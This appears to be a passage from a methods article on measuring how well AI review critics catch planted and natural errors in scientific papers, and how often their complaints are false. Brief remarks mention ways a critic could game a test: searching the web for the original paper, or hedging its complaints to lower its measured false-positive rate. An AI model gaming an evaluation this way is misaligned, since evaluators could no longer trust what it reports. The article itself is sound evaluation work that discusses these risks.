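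| Is this AI complaint correct? | 340 | 87.6% | 0.47 | 0.84 |
| How significant is it? (three grades, human and AI) | 743 | 59.9% | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Is there enough evidence? (human and AI) | 583 | 88.0% | 0.12 | 0.86 |

For the 568 complaints in the first row, kappa suggests that the experts barely agreed, while AC1, another chance-corrected measure, suggests that they agreed almost perfectly.

The difference comes from how the two measures define chance. The published figures imply that each expert called about 90% of the human complaints correct. Two experts who said "correct" at random that often would agree 83% of the time, which is the chance level kappa uses. The experts agreed 84.7% of the time, about 2 percentage points above that level out of a possible 17. AC1 uses the same formula, but its estimate of chance agreement shrinks as the answers become more one-sided. Here that estimate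 is about 17%, so the same 84.7% agreement is about 68 points above chance.

Kappa can therefore be very low even when two people nearly always give the same answer. It can also rank questions in the opposite order from how often people give the same answer. By kappa, the experts agreed more about significance than about evidence, even though they gave the same answer 60% of the time on significance and 88% of the time on evidence.

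Studies of referees' verdicts have the same problem. *Inter-rater reliability and validity of peer reviews in an interdisciplinary field*, a study of conference reviews, cites an analysis of referee recommendations at a German medical journal in which kappa was 0.16 and AC1 0.63. So Bornmann's mean kappa of 0.17 doesn't necessarily mean that referees usually disagreed.

The low kappa is still informative, though, so it would be a mistake to just replace it with AC1. If the two experts were equally strict, the published figures imply that both called about 470 of the 568 human complaints correct, disagreed on 87, and both called only 11 incorrect. So when one expert rejected a human complaint, the other agreed only about one time in five. When one rejected an AI complaint, the other agreed a little more than half the time. AC1 is almost the same for human and AI complaints, so it doesn't reflect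 this difference.

The weakness of AC1 is clearer when the judgement is rarer. At NeurIPS 2021, two sets of committees could flag the duplicated papers for ethics review. One set flagged 23 and the other flagged 22, with only 3 papers in common. Across all 882 duplicated papers, raw agreement is 96%, kappa is 0.11 and AC1 is 0.95. Kappa is the better measure here, because the committees disagreed about 39 of the 42 papers that either set flagged.

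The safest approach is to publish the counts behind the coefficient, as Cortes and Lawrence did. The most useful number for testing a critic is often the share of "false" verdicts that a second judge confirms. If that share is only one in five, a single expert's rejection is weak evidence that a complaint is false.

The experts agreed less often about significance overall, giving the same grade to 60.2% of the human complaints and 59.3% of the AI ones. Strict precision therefore depends heavily on who grades the complaints.

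### Error or expertise?

Researchers have argued for decades about what low agreement means. One side comes from psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, and its best-known statement is Domenic Cicchetti's 1991 survey of referee reliability. On this view, a referee's rating measures the paper's quality, so if two referees rate the same paper differently, at least one rating is wrong, as with two thermometers that show different temperatures in the same room. The usual remedy is to take more readings or use better instruments.

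Averaging the ratings of more referees raises reliability, but slowly. If one referee's ratings have a reliability of *R*, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the average of *k* referees a reliability of *kR* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*R*). Starting from Bornmann's 0.34, three referees would reach 0.61, and reaching 0.80 would take eight. Choosing referees better may help more. Bornmann's team describes a grant review trial where a small group of specialists read every proposal in their own subfield. With an average of 4.3 readers per proposal, their ratings of the applicants reached a reliability of 0.88. Applicants may be easier to rate than manuscripts, but the result suggests that some disagreement is avoidable.

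The philosopher Carole Lee set out the other view in 2012, in *A Kuhnian Critique of Psychometric Research on Peer Review*. She draws on Thomas Kuhn, who argued that scientists can share standards, such as accuracy and simplicity, and still reasonably differ in how they apply them. Two competent referees may therefore rate a paper differently without either being mistaken. Lee concludes that nobody can know how much of the disagreement between referees is reasonable until researchers study the reasons behind the ratings.

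In a reply to Cicchetti, John Bailar went further and argued that too much agreement is a bad sign, because it suggests that the editor chose redundant referees. An editor who sends a heart trial to a cardiologist and a statistician hopes for two different reports. Kim and colleagues cite research showing that more diverse groups of referees cover more of a paper and repeat one another less.

The evidence on ratings does not settle the argument. The conference study covered 443 reviews of 145 submissions to an interdisciplinary meeting. Agreement between referees was poor, but those from a paper's own discipline did not rate it significantly differently from outsiders. This second finding is evidence against a simple version of the expertise view, in which referees disagree mainly because they come from different fields, but not against Lee's argument, which concerns disagreement within a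 field.

Cortes and Lawrence tried to measure the subjective part of the scores. After correcting for referees who are generally harsh or generous, they attributed half of the remaining variation to opinions particular to one referee. But their model can't distinguish a considered difference of opinion from a careless reading, since both produce variation that the other referees don't share.

The question is easier for complaints, because an expert can check each one. The experts in Kim's study called about 90% of the human complaints correct, yet about 74% of one referee's complaints had no match in another's report. Even if all the incorrect complaints were unshared, more than 85% of the unshared complaints would still be correct. In this sample, then, low overlap mostly means that referees noticed different real problems. Leading journals went on to publish these papers, so the referees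 may have been better than average.

This supports Lee's side on precision. It is less reassuring about recall, because a valid complaint that appears in only one report is a problem the other referee did not raise. Specialisation may excuse the omission, but an editor who had used only that referee would not have heard about the problem.

### Grading an AI critic by its match to human reviews

Testers often grade AI critics by how closely they match human reviewers, because the human reviews already exist. In the slides published by Khuong and colleagues, Nihar Shah objects to testing an AI on how well it predicts human scores, because those scores are subjective and biased. At NeurIPS in 2021, two human committees reached the same verdict on 77% of papers, but a program that rejected everything would also have matched about 77% of the verdicts. An AI critic that matched human verdicts at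 that rate might therefore be as good as a second committee, or it might not have read the papers.

Matching complaints is more informative, but only if the tester doesn't treat an unmatched complaint as false. Suppose an AI critic is never wrong, and human referees each independently catch 30% of the flaws. On average, 30% of the critic's complaints will match one referee's report, 51% will match at least one of two reports, and 66% at least one of three. A tester who counted the rest as false would report a precision that rises with the number of referees, although the critic's true precision is 100% in every case.

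GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote their reviews for Kim's experiment in December 2025. A match was little evidence that a complaint was correct. The experts judged 84.4% of the matched complaints correct, compared with 82% of the unmatched ones, a difference small enough to be chance. Out of 100 AI complaints, a tester who trusted only matches would throw out 26, about 21 of them correct, and keep 74, about 12 of them incorrect. A match was slightly better evidence of importance. Among the correct complaints, 63.5% of the matched ones got the highest significance grade, compared with 57.6% of the unmatched ones.

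The same caution applies to recall measured against human reports. On average, one AI critic raised 27.1% of the complaints in a human referee's report, slightly more than the 25.8% that another human referee raised. Testers who publish a recall figure for an AI critic should give the human figure next to it.

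## Measuring what an AI critic catches

Planting errors in papers can reveal flaws that both an AI critic and human referees miss, which comparing the two can't do. The method is far cheaper with AI critics than it was at the medical journals, because nobody has to recruit hundreds of referees and a language model can write the errors. Zubeldia and colleagues planted 357 errors in 30 papers, ran more than a dozen critics on them and had other models judge the results, all for about $930 in model fees.

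When one program writes hundreds of errors and another decides whether a critic caught them, a mistake by either one can change the critic's measured recall without anyone noticing.

### Choosing the papers

If a model's training data included the original paper, the model may detect a changed number from memory, without checking anything. Its recall would then be higher than on a new manuscript. Zubeldia's team avoided this by using preprints from two days, 22 April and 15 July 2026, both after the knowledge cut-off of every model they ran. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) used submissions to the 2026 ICLR conference for the same reason.

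The benchmark for AAAI's AI critic was less strict. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) planted errors in papers from AAAI's 2025 conference and ran a critic built on GPT-5, whose training data ends in September 2024. Some of those papers may have been online as preprints by then. The critic could also search the web in one of its stages, and Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Imitation* that a critic that finds the original paper can compare the two versions. A tester can check the critic's log for such searches. To test whether the critic remembers the originals, the tester can plant the same kinds of error in older and newer papers and see whether it does much better on the older ones.

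A critic can legitimately use its knowledge of a field, but this makes results from one field hard to apply to another. Three models with a detailed prompt and no tools caught 47.4% of Zubeldia's citation errors in machine-learning papers but only 16.7% in astrophysics papers. About a quarter of the gap arose because more of the machine-learning errors were recognisable without opening the cited paper. The rest probably reflects how well the models know each literature. Most tests of AI critics use machine-learning papers, so they may overstate how well the same critics would do in other fields.

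### Writing errors that are worth catching

Research teams use different lists of error types. Zubeldia's covers citations, numbers, mathematics and general issues (such as an abstract that contradicts the paper), each at three severities. For numbers, a subtle error changes 0.34 to 0.35 in the abstract, a clear one changes −1.5 to −5.1, and a blatant one changes 14 dwarf galaxies to 140. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted false claims, faulty reasoning, experimental errors and small changes to formulas. One planted sentence, for example, reverses cause and effect.

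If the planted errors are too easy to find, every critic scores near the top and the test can't tell them apart. This happened to Litvak, who had to rewrite the errors several times and began deleting text as well as altering it.

Severity labels can also mislead. In Zubeldia's machine-learning papers, the critics caught 71% of the subtle general issues, 45% of the clear ones and 81% of the blatant ones. The "subtle" ones included typos and repeated words, which are easy to spot but unimportant. Teo and colleagues tried to tie severity to the paper's argument instead. When they had GPT-4.1 alter randomly chosen passages, some changes contradicted a claim in the abstract and others a minor implementation detail. They then had another model map each paper's claims, evidence and methods as a network, and counted an error as more severe the fewer links separated it from a main claim. This produced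 1,164 contradictions in 257 papers, and critics caught a larger share of those close to a main claim.

The number of errors per copy matters too. Teo's and Biswas's teams planted one, Zubeldia's team planted four, and Nguyen's team planted between 29 and 60. Almost no paper that a critic reviews in practice will have dozens of errors, and testing on such papers penalises critics that write short reports. Nguyen's full benchmark scored most critics on about 32 errors per paper, so a tool that lists its ten most important complaints could catch at most about a third of them, unless one complaint covered several errors. The commercial tool Reviewer3, which works roughly this way, caught 26.5%.

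Even with four errors per copy, a blatant error might distract the critic from a subtle one. Zubeldia and colleagues found that critics caught 47% of errors when the worst other error in the copy was subtle, 50% when it was clear and 45% when it was blatant. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. Because every copy had four errors, they could not test whether the presence of other errors matters.

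### Checking that the errors are errors

A program can easily confirm that an edit changed the text and that the paper still compiles, but it is harder to establish whether the edit created an error. If someone changes a sample size everywhere it appears, for example, no reader can know that it is wrong. Alharbi therefore made sure that something in each paper still contradicted the altered passage, and criticizes earlier tests for rarely doing this.

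Nguyen's team had one model write the errors and another filter out those that looked like typos or contradicted nothing. One of the researchers checked 40 of those that remained by hand and judged 33 valid, 5 ambiguous and 2 not to be errors. In one case the program had replaced only part of a number, producing the garbled expression 5 × 10⁻¹² 10⁻⁶.

Invalid planted errors can make measured recall too low or too high. The best critic in Nguyen's test caught 71.6% of the planted errors. Assuming 17.5% of all the planted errors were invalid, its recall on the valid ones would be 87% if it rightly ignored every invalid one, or 66% if it reported them all.

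For the AAAI benchmark, two people independently checked 35 of the 783 planted errors. They agreed that 22 were valid errors a review should mention and that 9 were too minor, and they disagreed about the other 4.

| What the error affects | Errors planted | Caught with a single prompt | Caught by AAAI's full critic | Valid according to both checkers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story (the problem and the claimed contribution) | 153 | 35% | 67% | 5 of 6 |
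| Presentation | 173 | 42% | 57% | 3 of 7 |
| Evaluations | 159 | 52% | 75% | 5 of 8 |
| Correctness | 144 | 61% | 76% | 6 of 7 |
| Significance | 154 | 26% | 45% | 3 of 7 |
| All | 783 | 43% | 64% | 22 of 35 |

The full critic had its lowest recall on presentation and significance, where the checkers also rejected the most errors. The samples are tiny, but some of its apparent misses may have been trivial errors that it sensibly chose not to mention. The comparison between the two critics is more reliable than either recall figure alone, because both were tested on the same errors.

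### Running the critic

A recall figure applies to a particular combination of model, prompt and tools. Zubeldia and colleagues ran several critics twice, once with a one-sentence request for a referee report and once with nearly 6,000 words of instructions taken from their own critic, Skepthical. Claude Code is a program that lets Claude Opus 4.7 read files, run code and download papers.

| Critic | Astrophysics, one sentence | Astrophysics, detailed instructions | Machine learning, one sentence | Machine learning, detailed instructions |
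|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% | 63.9% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% | 43.9% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% | 11.1% | 51.1% |
| Claude Code | 28.8% | 61.0% | 34.4% | 73.3% |

With the short prompt, the models differed by about 50 percentage points. The detailed instructions helped the weaker models most. Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly needed to be told to look for errors, so a tester who used only the short prompt might wrongly conclude that it can't find them.

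But instructions can also reveal which errors were planted. A 471-word prompt that just named the four planted error types, with a brief example of each, produced most of the gain. An ordinary user doesn't know which errors a paper contains, so testers should also report recall with a general prompt. In Alharbi's experiment, a one-sentence instruction to check numbers and figures against the rest of the paper raised recall from 12.1% to 22.2%.

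Access to tools helped only when the critic used them. With the short prompt, Claude Code read the paper and answered without running any code, and it caught fewer errors than a single call to the same model. With the detailed instructions, it wrote 21 multi-line scripts across the astrophysics papers and caught 91% of the numerical errors, compared with 79% for the single call. It could also have downloaded the cited papers, but it never did. Skepthical, which has to read the cited papers, caught 46.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other critic caught more than 26.7%. In machine learning, where the models knew the literature better, requiring the critic to read the cited papers gave no clear advantage.

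Hidden limits and unannounced updates can also distort the results. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, another of the tools tested, reads only the first 15 pages of a paper, so it can't catch errors on later pages. Litvak notes that companies sometimes replace a model without changing its name, so he lists the date of every run.

### Deciding whether a complaint matches

A vague complaint about the right paragraph shouldn't count as a catch. In Nguyen's test, a complaint had to quote the altered passage. A model then rated from 1 to 5 how well the explanation matched the planted error, and a rating of 3 or higher counted as a catch.

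Model judges make mistakes in both directions. Zubeldia used three models from different companies as judges and took their majority decision. For one paper, a researcher judged the same 132 cases without seeing the models' decisions and agreed with them on 127. In the other five, the models had credited a catch that the researcher rejected, so recall on that paper was 34.8% by the models' decisions and 31.1% by the researcher's.

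Teo's judge, OpenAI's o3, was too strict. In a check of one critic's reviews, it recognised only 86.8% of the genuine catches. It almost never credited a false catch, and correctly returned "not caught" for 99.9% of reviews of unaltered papers. With such a judge, a measured recall of 50% would mean a true recall of about 58% (50 divided by 0.868). Running the judge on reviews of unaltered papers is an easy way to detect false credit, but a person has to read some of the verdicts to find out how many real catches it misses.

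The tester also has to decide whether to judge the critic's final review or its intermediate output. In the AAAI critic, the stage that looks for problems of significance caught 53% of them, but the final review mentioned only 45%. *ProReviewer* (2026), which presents another AI critic, describes the same failure, with some errors appearing in the critic's working notes but not in its review. The notes help diagnose the failure, but an author or editor benefits only from what the review mentions.

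### What the tests found

These tests build on smaller ones. In 2023, Ryan Liu and Nihar Shah found that GPT-4 caught the planted error in about half of the short papers written for their test. Shah reports in slides published by Khuong and colleagues that he and other colleagues released FLAWS, a benchmark with 713 pairs of a full paper and a planted error, in 2025. The 2026 tests cover more fields, more kinds of error and complete reviewing tools. The table shows the best result from each, with Zubeldia's two fields listed separately.

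| Test | Run or published | Material | Best critic | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zubeldia and colleagues, astrophysics | After 22 April 2026 | 177 errors, 15 papers | Skepthical (several models) | 70.6% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, machine learning | After 15 July 2026 | 180 errors, 15 papers | GPT-5.5, detailed instructions | 81.1% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Published June 2026 | 24 papers from eight fields | OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 | 71.6% |
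| Litvak | Run June 2026 | 100 errors, 10 psychology papers | GPT-5.5, high reasoning effort | 71% |
| Biswas and colleagues | Published April 2026 | 783 errors, 120 AI papers | AAAI's critic with GPT-5 | 63.9% |
| *ProReviewer* | Published June 2026 | 115 errors, 115 papers | ProReviewer (a model with 8 billion parameters) | 27% |
| Alharbi | Published August 2026 | 145 errors, 55 machine-learning papers | Pixtral-Large, told to check | 25% |

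The last two rows are low partly because the critics used small or older models, which an institution can run on its own computers. No test includes a model newer than GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8, and newer models have since replaced both, so even the higher figures are probably below what is possible now. Several teams also tested their own tools, and a tool's developers know best which errors it is good at finding.

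Several of the best results are close to 70%, but AI critics have no fixed catch rate, just as human referees don't always catch 30%. In Zubeldia's test, GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions caught 91% of the mathematical errors in machine learning. In Nguyen's test, the same model caught only 47% of the small changes to formulas when run inside OpenAIReview, an open-source tool that reads a paper passage by passage. Nguyen's team had switched off the model's reasoning mode and planted far more errors in each paper, and either difference could explain the gap. The model's recall also ranged from 92% in econometrics to 46% in computational complexity, with only three papers from each field.

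Severity affected detection most for citation errors. In astrophysics, critics caught an average of 8.7% of the subtle citation errors, 13.1% of the clear ones and 24.3% of the blatant ones, excluding two critics that caught almost nothing. Across all error types, the best critics caught more than half of the subtle errors.

The two critics left out of those averages were small models trained specifically for reviewing. One, OpenReviewer-8B, had learned from about 79,000 human conference reviews. It caught 1.7% of the errors in machine-learning papers, the field it was trained on, so learning to write reviews evidently didn't teach it to check papers.

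### Errors made by leaving something out

Every critic in Litvak's test missed the same seven of the 100 errors. In all seven, Litvak had deleted information from the paper. In one case, he removed the statement about preregistration (whether the researchers had published their plan in advance) and the assurance that the paper reported all measures and exclusions. Without these, a reader can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and reported only the ones that worked, and a careful referee would ask about it.

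Omissions are hard to notice because nothing on the page looks wrong. A critic can find a false number by comparing it with another passage, but to notice a missing statement it has to know what the paper should have contained. Litvak mentions AbsenceBench, a test in which models did badly at identifying deleted passages even when given both the original and the edited text.

Some omissions are easier to catch than others. The critic caught 75% of the evaluation errors in the AAAI benchmark, a group that included missing baselines and missing metrics. Referees of AI papers often ask for baselines, so a model's training data includes many such requests. A checklist may help with less familiar omissions, as it helped the early-career researchers find gaps in clinical trial reports.

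Some of the seven may also be weak test items. Many sound psychology papers don't state that they report all measures, and Litvak only spot-checked his errors. If a panel of psychologists considered the missing statement trivial, the critics would have been right not to mention it.

### How far the figures can be compared with human ones

The typical referee in the medical experiments caught between a quarter and a third of the major errors, while the best AI critics caught about 70% in several of the newer tests. The two sets of experiments differ in almost every respect, so these rates don't establish that the AI critics are more than twice as good.

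The medical errors were mostly weaknesses in how a trial was designed, analysed or interpreted. Many of the errors in the AI tests are contradictions between two passages, which a program can find by comparing passages exhaustively. The referees wrote ordinary reports for an editor and could stop once they had reason to reject the paper, whereas some of the AI critics were explicitly told to look for errors. Referees in the training trials spent just under two hours on a review, while Skepthical takes about 24 minutes. Litvak's errors are the most similar to the medical ones, since they include problems of causal inference and generalisation, but no human referees read his altered papers.

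Shah did give the same papers to human referees and to GPT-4. Fewer than one in ten of his referees questioned the planted error. GPT-4 found one of the three errors consistently and another only sometimes, after the researchers had steered it, and it never found the third. GPT-4 did better than the referees, but that result rests on three errors in variants of one paper. For a stronger comparison, researchers could send Litvak's or Zubeldia's papers to referees with the same instructions as the AI critics and score both sets of reports the same way.

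### Do planted errors resemble natural ones?

An error planted in a finished paper usually contradicts another passage that still has the correct version. Natural errors often don't create such a contradiction. A researcher who misunderstands a statistical test, for example, may describe, run and interpret it wrongly throughout, so the paper is consistent. Planted-error tests therefore measure the ability to find inconsistencies better than the ability to find mistaken ideas.

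Language models also wrote most of the errors. Nguyen and colleagues warn that models may make mistakes that other models notice easily, which would overstate recall. The wording could also be a clue. Teo's team had people rate 50 of its altered passages and found that 34% did not follow coherently from the surrounding sentences, though only 8% sounded obviously written by AI. To check whether a critic is reacting to the wording, a tester can have the model that wrote the errors reword other sentences without changing their meaning, then count how often the critic objects to them.

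Measured recall also depends on the mix of errors. A critic that catches 90% of numerical slips and 30% of design flaws has a recall of 60% on a test with equal numbers of each, but 42% on papers where four in five errors are design flaws and the rest are numerical slips. Litvak spread his errors evenly over his categories because nobody knows the real proportions.

Withdrawn papers are a source of real errors. Teo and colleagues mention two research groups that searched a collection of withdrawn preprints for papers with at least one clear error. But such collections contain only errors that somebody found, and these were usually serious enough to make the authors withdraw the paper. Most of the papers are also old enough that the reasons for their withdrawal may be in newer models' training data.

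### Estimating the total from two critics

Capture-recapture, a method from ecology, can also estimate recall on ordinary papers, without planted errors. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, then catching another batch and counting how many have marks. Software engineers have used the same calculation to estimate how many defects remain in a program after several people have inspected it.

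Suppose critic A finds 30 valid flaws in a paper and critic B finds 24, with 12 in common. A found half of B's flaws. If B's flaws are a fair sample of all the flaws in the paper, A probably found half of the total, which must then be about 60:

estimated total = (30 × 24) / 12 = 60

A's estimated recall is 30/60, or 50%, and B's is 24/60, or 40%. Together they found 42 different flaws, so about 18 remain undiscovered.

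This works only if A is no more likely to find a flaw when B has found it too. Suppose the paper has another 40 flaws that neither critic can see, such as omissions. The two lists and the estimate of 60 stay the same, but the true total is 100 and A's true recall is 30%. Capture-recapture cannot detect flaws that neither critic can see, because they never appear on either list.

A milder version of the problem arises whenever some flaws are easier to find than others. In the earlier example, where half of a paper's 100 flaws were easier to find than the rest, the two referees found 30 flaws each on average, with 13 in common. The estimated total is 30 × 30 / 13, or about 69 instead of 100, so each referee's recall appears to be 43% when it is 30%.

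Planted errors can show how large this bias is, because the true total is known. In Zubeldia's astrophysics papers, Skepthical caught 70.6% of the 177 errors and Claude Code with detailed instructions caught 61.0%. The correlation between their catches was 0.27, which implies that they caught about 87 of the same errors. Capture-recapture would have estimated a total of about 155 errors and a recall of 80% for Skepthical, roughly ten points too high. These two critics overlapped relatively little, and a more similar pair would have produced a larger bias.

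The worst choice is to run the same critic twice. When Litvak ran his models three times, the extra runs found no more errors. Two such runs would produce nearly identical lists, so the formula would estimate recall at close to 100%. The tester also has to remove false complaints before counting. If 10 false complaints were added to A's list in the example and none matched B's, the estimated total would rise from 60 to 80.

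A human referee makes a better second critic than another AI does, since people and models notice different things. In Nguyen's comparison of reviews of 70 papers, human reviewers wrote 39% of all comments but 80% of those about novelty and other aspects of the paper as a whole. Kim found that one AI critic raised 27.1% of a referee's complaints. If most of those complaints were valid, this figure can be read as a capture-recapture estimate of the AI critic's recall. It may be too low, because referees look for some things that the AI critic doesn't, whereas an estimate from two AI critics is more likely to be too high. Flaws that neither people nor models notice would raise both estimates.

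## Measuring false and trivial complaints

Researchers can plant errors to see what a critic misses, but they need judges to determine how many of its other complaints are false or trivial. They have used outside scientists, members of their own team, panels of language models and ordinary users. In published studies, the share of AI critics' complaints judged good ranges from 27% to more than 90%, depending on the judge and on what counts as good.

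### Scientists rate every complaint

The most thorough attempt is the experiment by Kim and colleagues with papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 complaints, some by the journals' referees and some by GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. Each scientist worked on papers from their own subfield. A second scientist also rated 908 of the complaints, and each rating took about seven minutes on average. The scientists applied the same questions to the referees' complaints as to the AI ones.

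Scientists could mark a complaint as correct only if every aspect of its main point was right and clearly stated, and had to mark it as incorrect if they had even slight doubt. An unclear complaint about a real problem was therefore marked incorrect, just like a complaint about an imaginary one. Kim and colleagues call a complaint "fully positive" if it is correct, scores 2 out of 2 for significance and comes with enough evidence.

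The scientists also named the best and worst human referee of each paper. The figures below are averages over the papers. The AI reviews date from December 2025.

| Reviewer | Correct | Significance of correct complaints (0–2) | Enough evidence | Fully positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated referee | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated referee | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
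| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

Between 14% and 18% of the AI critics' complaints were incorrect, compared with 8% of the top-rated referees'. But the AI critics' correct complaints were more often about something important. For GPT-5.2, this more than made up for the errors. It scored 60.0% on the combined measure against the top-rated referees' 48.2%, a difference too large to be explained by chance. The other two critics scored about the same as the top-rated referees. All three scored clearly higher than the lowest-rated referees on the combined measure, though their advantage in correctness could be due to chance.

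These percentages don't show how many complaints each reviewer made. The AI critics could make at most five per paper and were told to put the most significant first, while the referees had no limit. Over the whole study, the top-rated referees received 544 fully positive ratings out of 1,139, and GPT-5.2 received 259 out of 442. An author would have got about twice as many good complaints from the top-rated referee as from GPT-5.2, but also about three times as many that fell short in some way. Kim and colleagues describe the limit as a stricter bar for the AI critics, but it more likely helped their precision, because a referee who adds a page of typos after the main objections lowers their own precision.

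The scientists' overall impressions were also less favourable to GPT-5.2 than the combined measure was. They judged its review at least as good as the top-rated referee's in 48.6% of cases. One plausible reason is that readers value a review for the number of real problems it raises as well as for the share of its complaints that are good.

Two features of the design could have biased the results. The same scientist rated the complaints and chose the top-rated referee, so the choice partly reflects those ratings, which favours the referees. The scientists must also have known which reviews came from AI, because they had to say which AI critics matched the referees. This could have made them harsher or more generous, and the study can't show which.

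Of the scientists' 260 written comments about the AI critics' weaknesses, 37 described a critic calling something missing when the paper contained it, as with the air-quality paper's calibration procedure. Kim's team attributes these errors to details lost when a critic had read more text than it could hold at once and replaced the earlier text with a summary. Nine comments described critics that faulted a manuscript on the basis of evidence published after it was written. Accurate but unreasonable complaints drew more comments than either of these errors. Of these comments, 54 described critics that lacked knowledge of the field's norms, and 46 described demands that were excessive or outside the paper's scope.

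The strict rule for correctness gives much higher rates of false complaints than a more cautious count would. If a complaint counts as false only when two scientists independently reject it, the published agreement figures imply that about 7% of the AI complaints and 2% of the referees' complaints were false. The AI critics have the higher rate under both counts.

### Researchers check claimed mistakes

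A critic's complaints are easier to judge if it reports only mistakes that can be checked against a right answer. The GPT-5 checker built by Bianchi and colleagues ignores novelty, experimental design and writing quality. One model call looks for mistakes, and a second re-examines each one and discards those that seem to be false alarms. In a 2018 paper on word embeddings, for example, the checker reported that a dataset described as having 30 million text pairs really had about 0.3 million, which anyone can check by looking up the dataset.

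The checker's precision was 83.2% (263 of 316 complaints), or slightly less than one false complaint per paper across the 60 papers the team examined. This precision is close to the correctness rates in Kim's study, but the checker had an easier task because it could skip anything debatable. Two thirds of the confirmed mistakes were minor, and an experienced referee might have noticed many of these but thought them too trivial to report.

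The researchers who built the checker also judged its findings, dividing the papers among themselves at random. They had an interest in a good result, but that matters less when judging a miscalculated table entry than a question of taste. The choice of papers probably matters more, because the checker had flagged a potentially substantive mistake in all 60, but in only about 27% of the 2,500 papers it had read. If such papers contain more real mistakes, the checker's precision would be lower on the rest.

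The checker's recall of 60.0% comes from 90 errors planted in five other papers, and natural mistakes may be harder or easier to find than planted ones. If the checker caught 60% of the natural mistakes in the 60 papers, the 263 confirmed ones would imply a total of about 438, or seven per paper, but the total would be about 877 if it caught only 30%.

### Critics review clean copies

A clean copy is the same paper without planted errors. Testers use it to count false complaints because the planted errors would raise the critic's precision.

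A clean copy still has whatever mistakes its authors made, so a complaint about it can be valid. Zubeldia and colleagues therefore had software judge the complaints that their critics made about 15 clean astrophysics papers and 15 clean machine-learning papers. GPT-4.1 first picked out the definite complaints from each review, leaving aside points that the critic had made with low confidence or that were open to interpretation. What happened next depended on the subject:

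| Subject of the complaint | How the system judged it |
|---|---|
| Citations | Two models read the cited papers, and a third broke ties |
| Numbers | GPT-4.1 turned the complaint into a calculation, which a program then ran |
| Mathematics | The mathematics module of Skepthical checked it with algebra software |
| General issues | Three models from different companies read the whole paper and voted |

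Each complaint was classified as confirmed, false or ambiguous. In astrophysics, the false-positive rate was below 9% for every critic except the two small models trained for reviewing. In machine learning, it was below 10% for six of the nine other critics, and between 11.5% and 22.7% for single models given the detailed instructions. Skepthical's rate was low in both fields, at 2.8% of 106 complaints in astrophysics and 4.0% of 99 in machine learning.

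Ambiguous complaints don't count as false in these rates. Suppose a critic makes 100 complaints, of which the judges confirm 70, call 5 false and find 25 ambiguous. The false-positive rate is 5%, which suggests a precision of 95%. If the ambiguous complaints also counted as bad, precision would be 70%. If they were left out, it would be 93%. Kim's scientists had no ambiguous category and had to count doubtful complaints as incorrect, so their rates for AI critics would have looked worse even if they had judged the same complaints the same way.

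The initial filtering by GPT-4.1 has a similar effect. If a critic writes that the authors "may wish to check" a correct equation, the complaint may never reach the judges, although it still takes up the author's time. A critic could improve its rate by hedging more. Trivial complaints don't lower the rate either, because a real typo counts as a confirmed issue.

The share of complaints that are false can also rise while the critic makes fewer false complaints. With a one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 made 131 complaints about the clean machine-learning papers, of which 12 (9%) were false. With detailed instructions, it made 69, of which 9 (13%) were false. The share rose because the instructions mainly reduced the number of general complaints, which were rarely false.

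Mathematical complaints were by far the least reliable. Across the critics based on leading models, the system judged 30% of them false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of the general complaints. Mathematical complaints made up half of the false complaints in both fields. Some difference is unsurprising, since a model can easily misread an equation or overlook a definition from three pages earlier.

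But the mathematical complaints also had a different judge from the general ones. A panel of models may tend to accept a general complaint that sounds reasonable, while the mathematics module may fail to reproduce a valid argument. Bianchi's results suggest that the 67% is not typical of machine learning. Mathematical mistakes made up 54% of everything the GPT-5 checker reported. If that share also held for the 316 complaints that people examined, about 171 were mathematical, and at most 31% of those were false, even if all 53 false complaints were mathematical. The gap may be partly because the checker checked each mistake twice, and the difference in judges may explain the rest.

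Using Skepthical's module as the judge creates a more obvious problem when Skepthical is also the critic being evaluated. The same software then helps both to produce a mathematical complaint and to decide whether it is valid, so it could make the same mistake twice. This might be one reason for Skepthical's low rates.

The models on the panel for general issues also often disagreed. The correlation between two judges' votes was about 0.9 when they decided whether a critic had caught a planted error, but only between 0.32 and 0.58 when they decided whether a general complaint was false. For planted errors, the judges had a description of the error to compare with the review, while for general complaints they had to work out for themselves whether the paper had a problem. Zubeldia's team compared the models' decisions with a person's only for planted errors in one paper, so nobody knows how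 accurate the false-positive verdicts are. The method's main advantage is its low cost, since a tester can rerun it for every new critic without recruiting scientists.

### Users vote on complaints

The cheapest way to judge a critic's complaints is to have its users do it. Nguyen and colleagues put OpenAIReview on a public website, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the model, and analysed thirteen weeks of use in a study published in June 2026. The site produced 1,360 reviews with 27,587 complaints, about 20 per review. Users could vote for or against each complaint and mark it as resolved.

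They cast 407 votes in favour and 283 against. To explain the votes against, Nguyen's team had another model, Gemini 3 Flash, read each complaint together with the paper and choose the most likely reason for the vote.

| Likely reason for the vote against | Complaints | Share |
|---|---|---|
| False | 109 | 38.5% |
| Correct, but the user dismissed it | 63 | 22.3% |
| Trivial | 49 | 17.3% |
| Unreasonable request for detail | 43 | 15.2% |
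| Caused by an error in converting the file to text | 18 | 6.4% |
| Unclear | 1 | 0.4% |

An unreasonable request asks for detail that a paper doesn't need, much like the complaint about the CERN paper. Trivial complaints and unreasonable requests total 92, nearly as many as the false complaints, so eliminating every false complaint would still leave many of these users annoyed.

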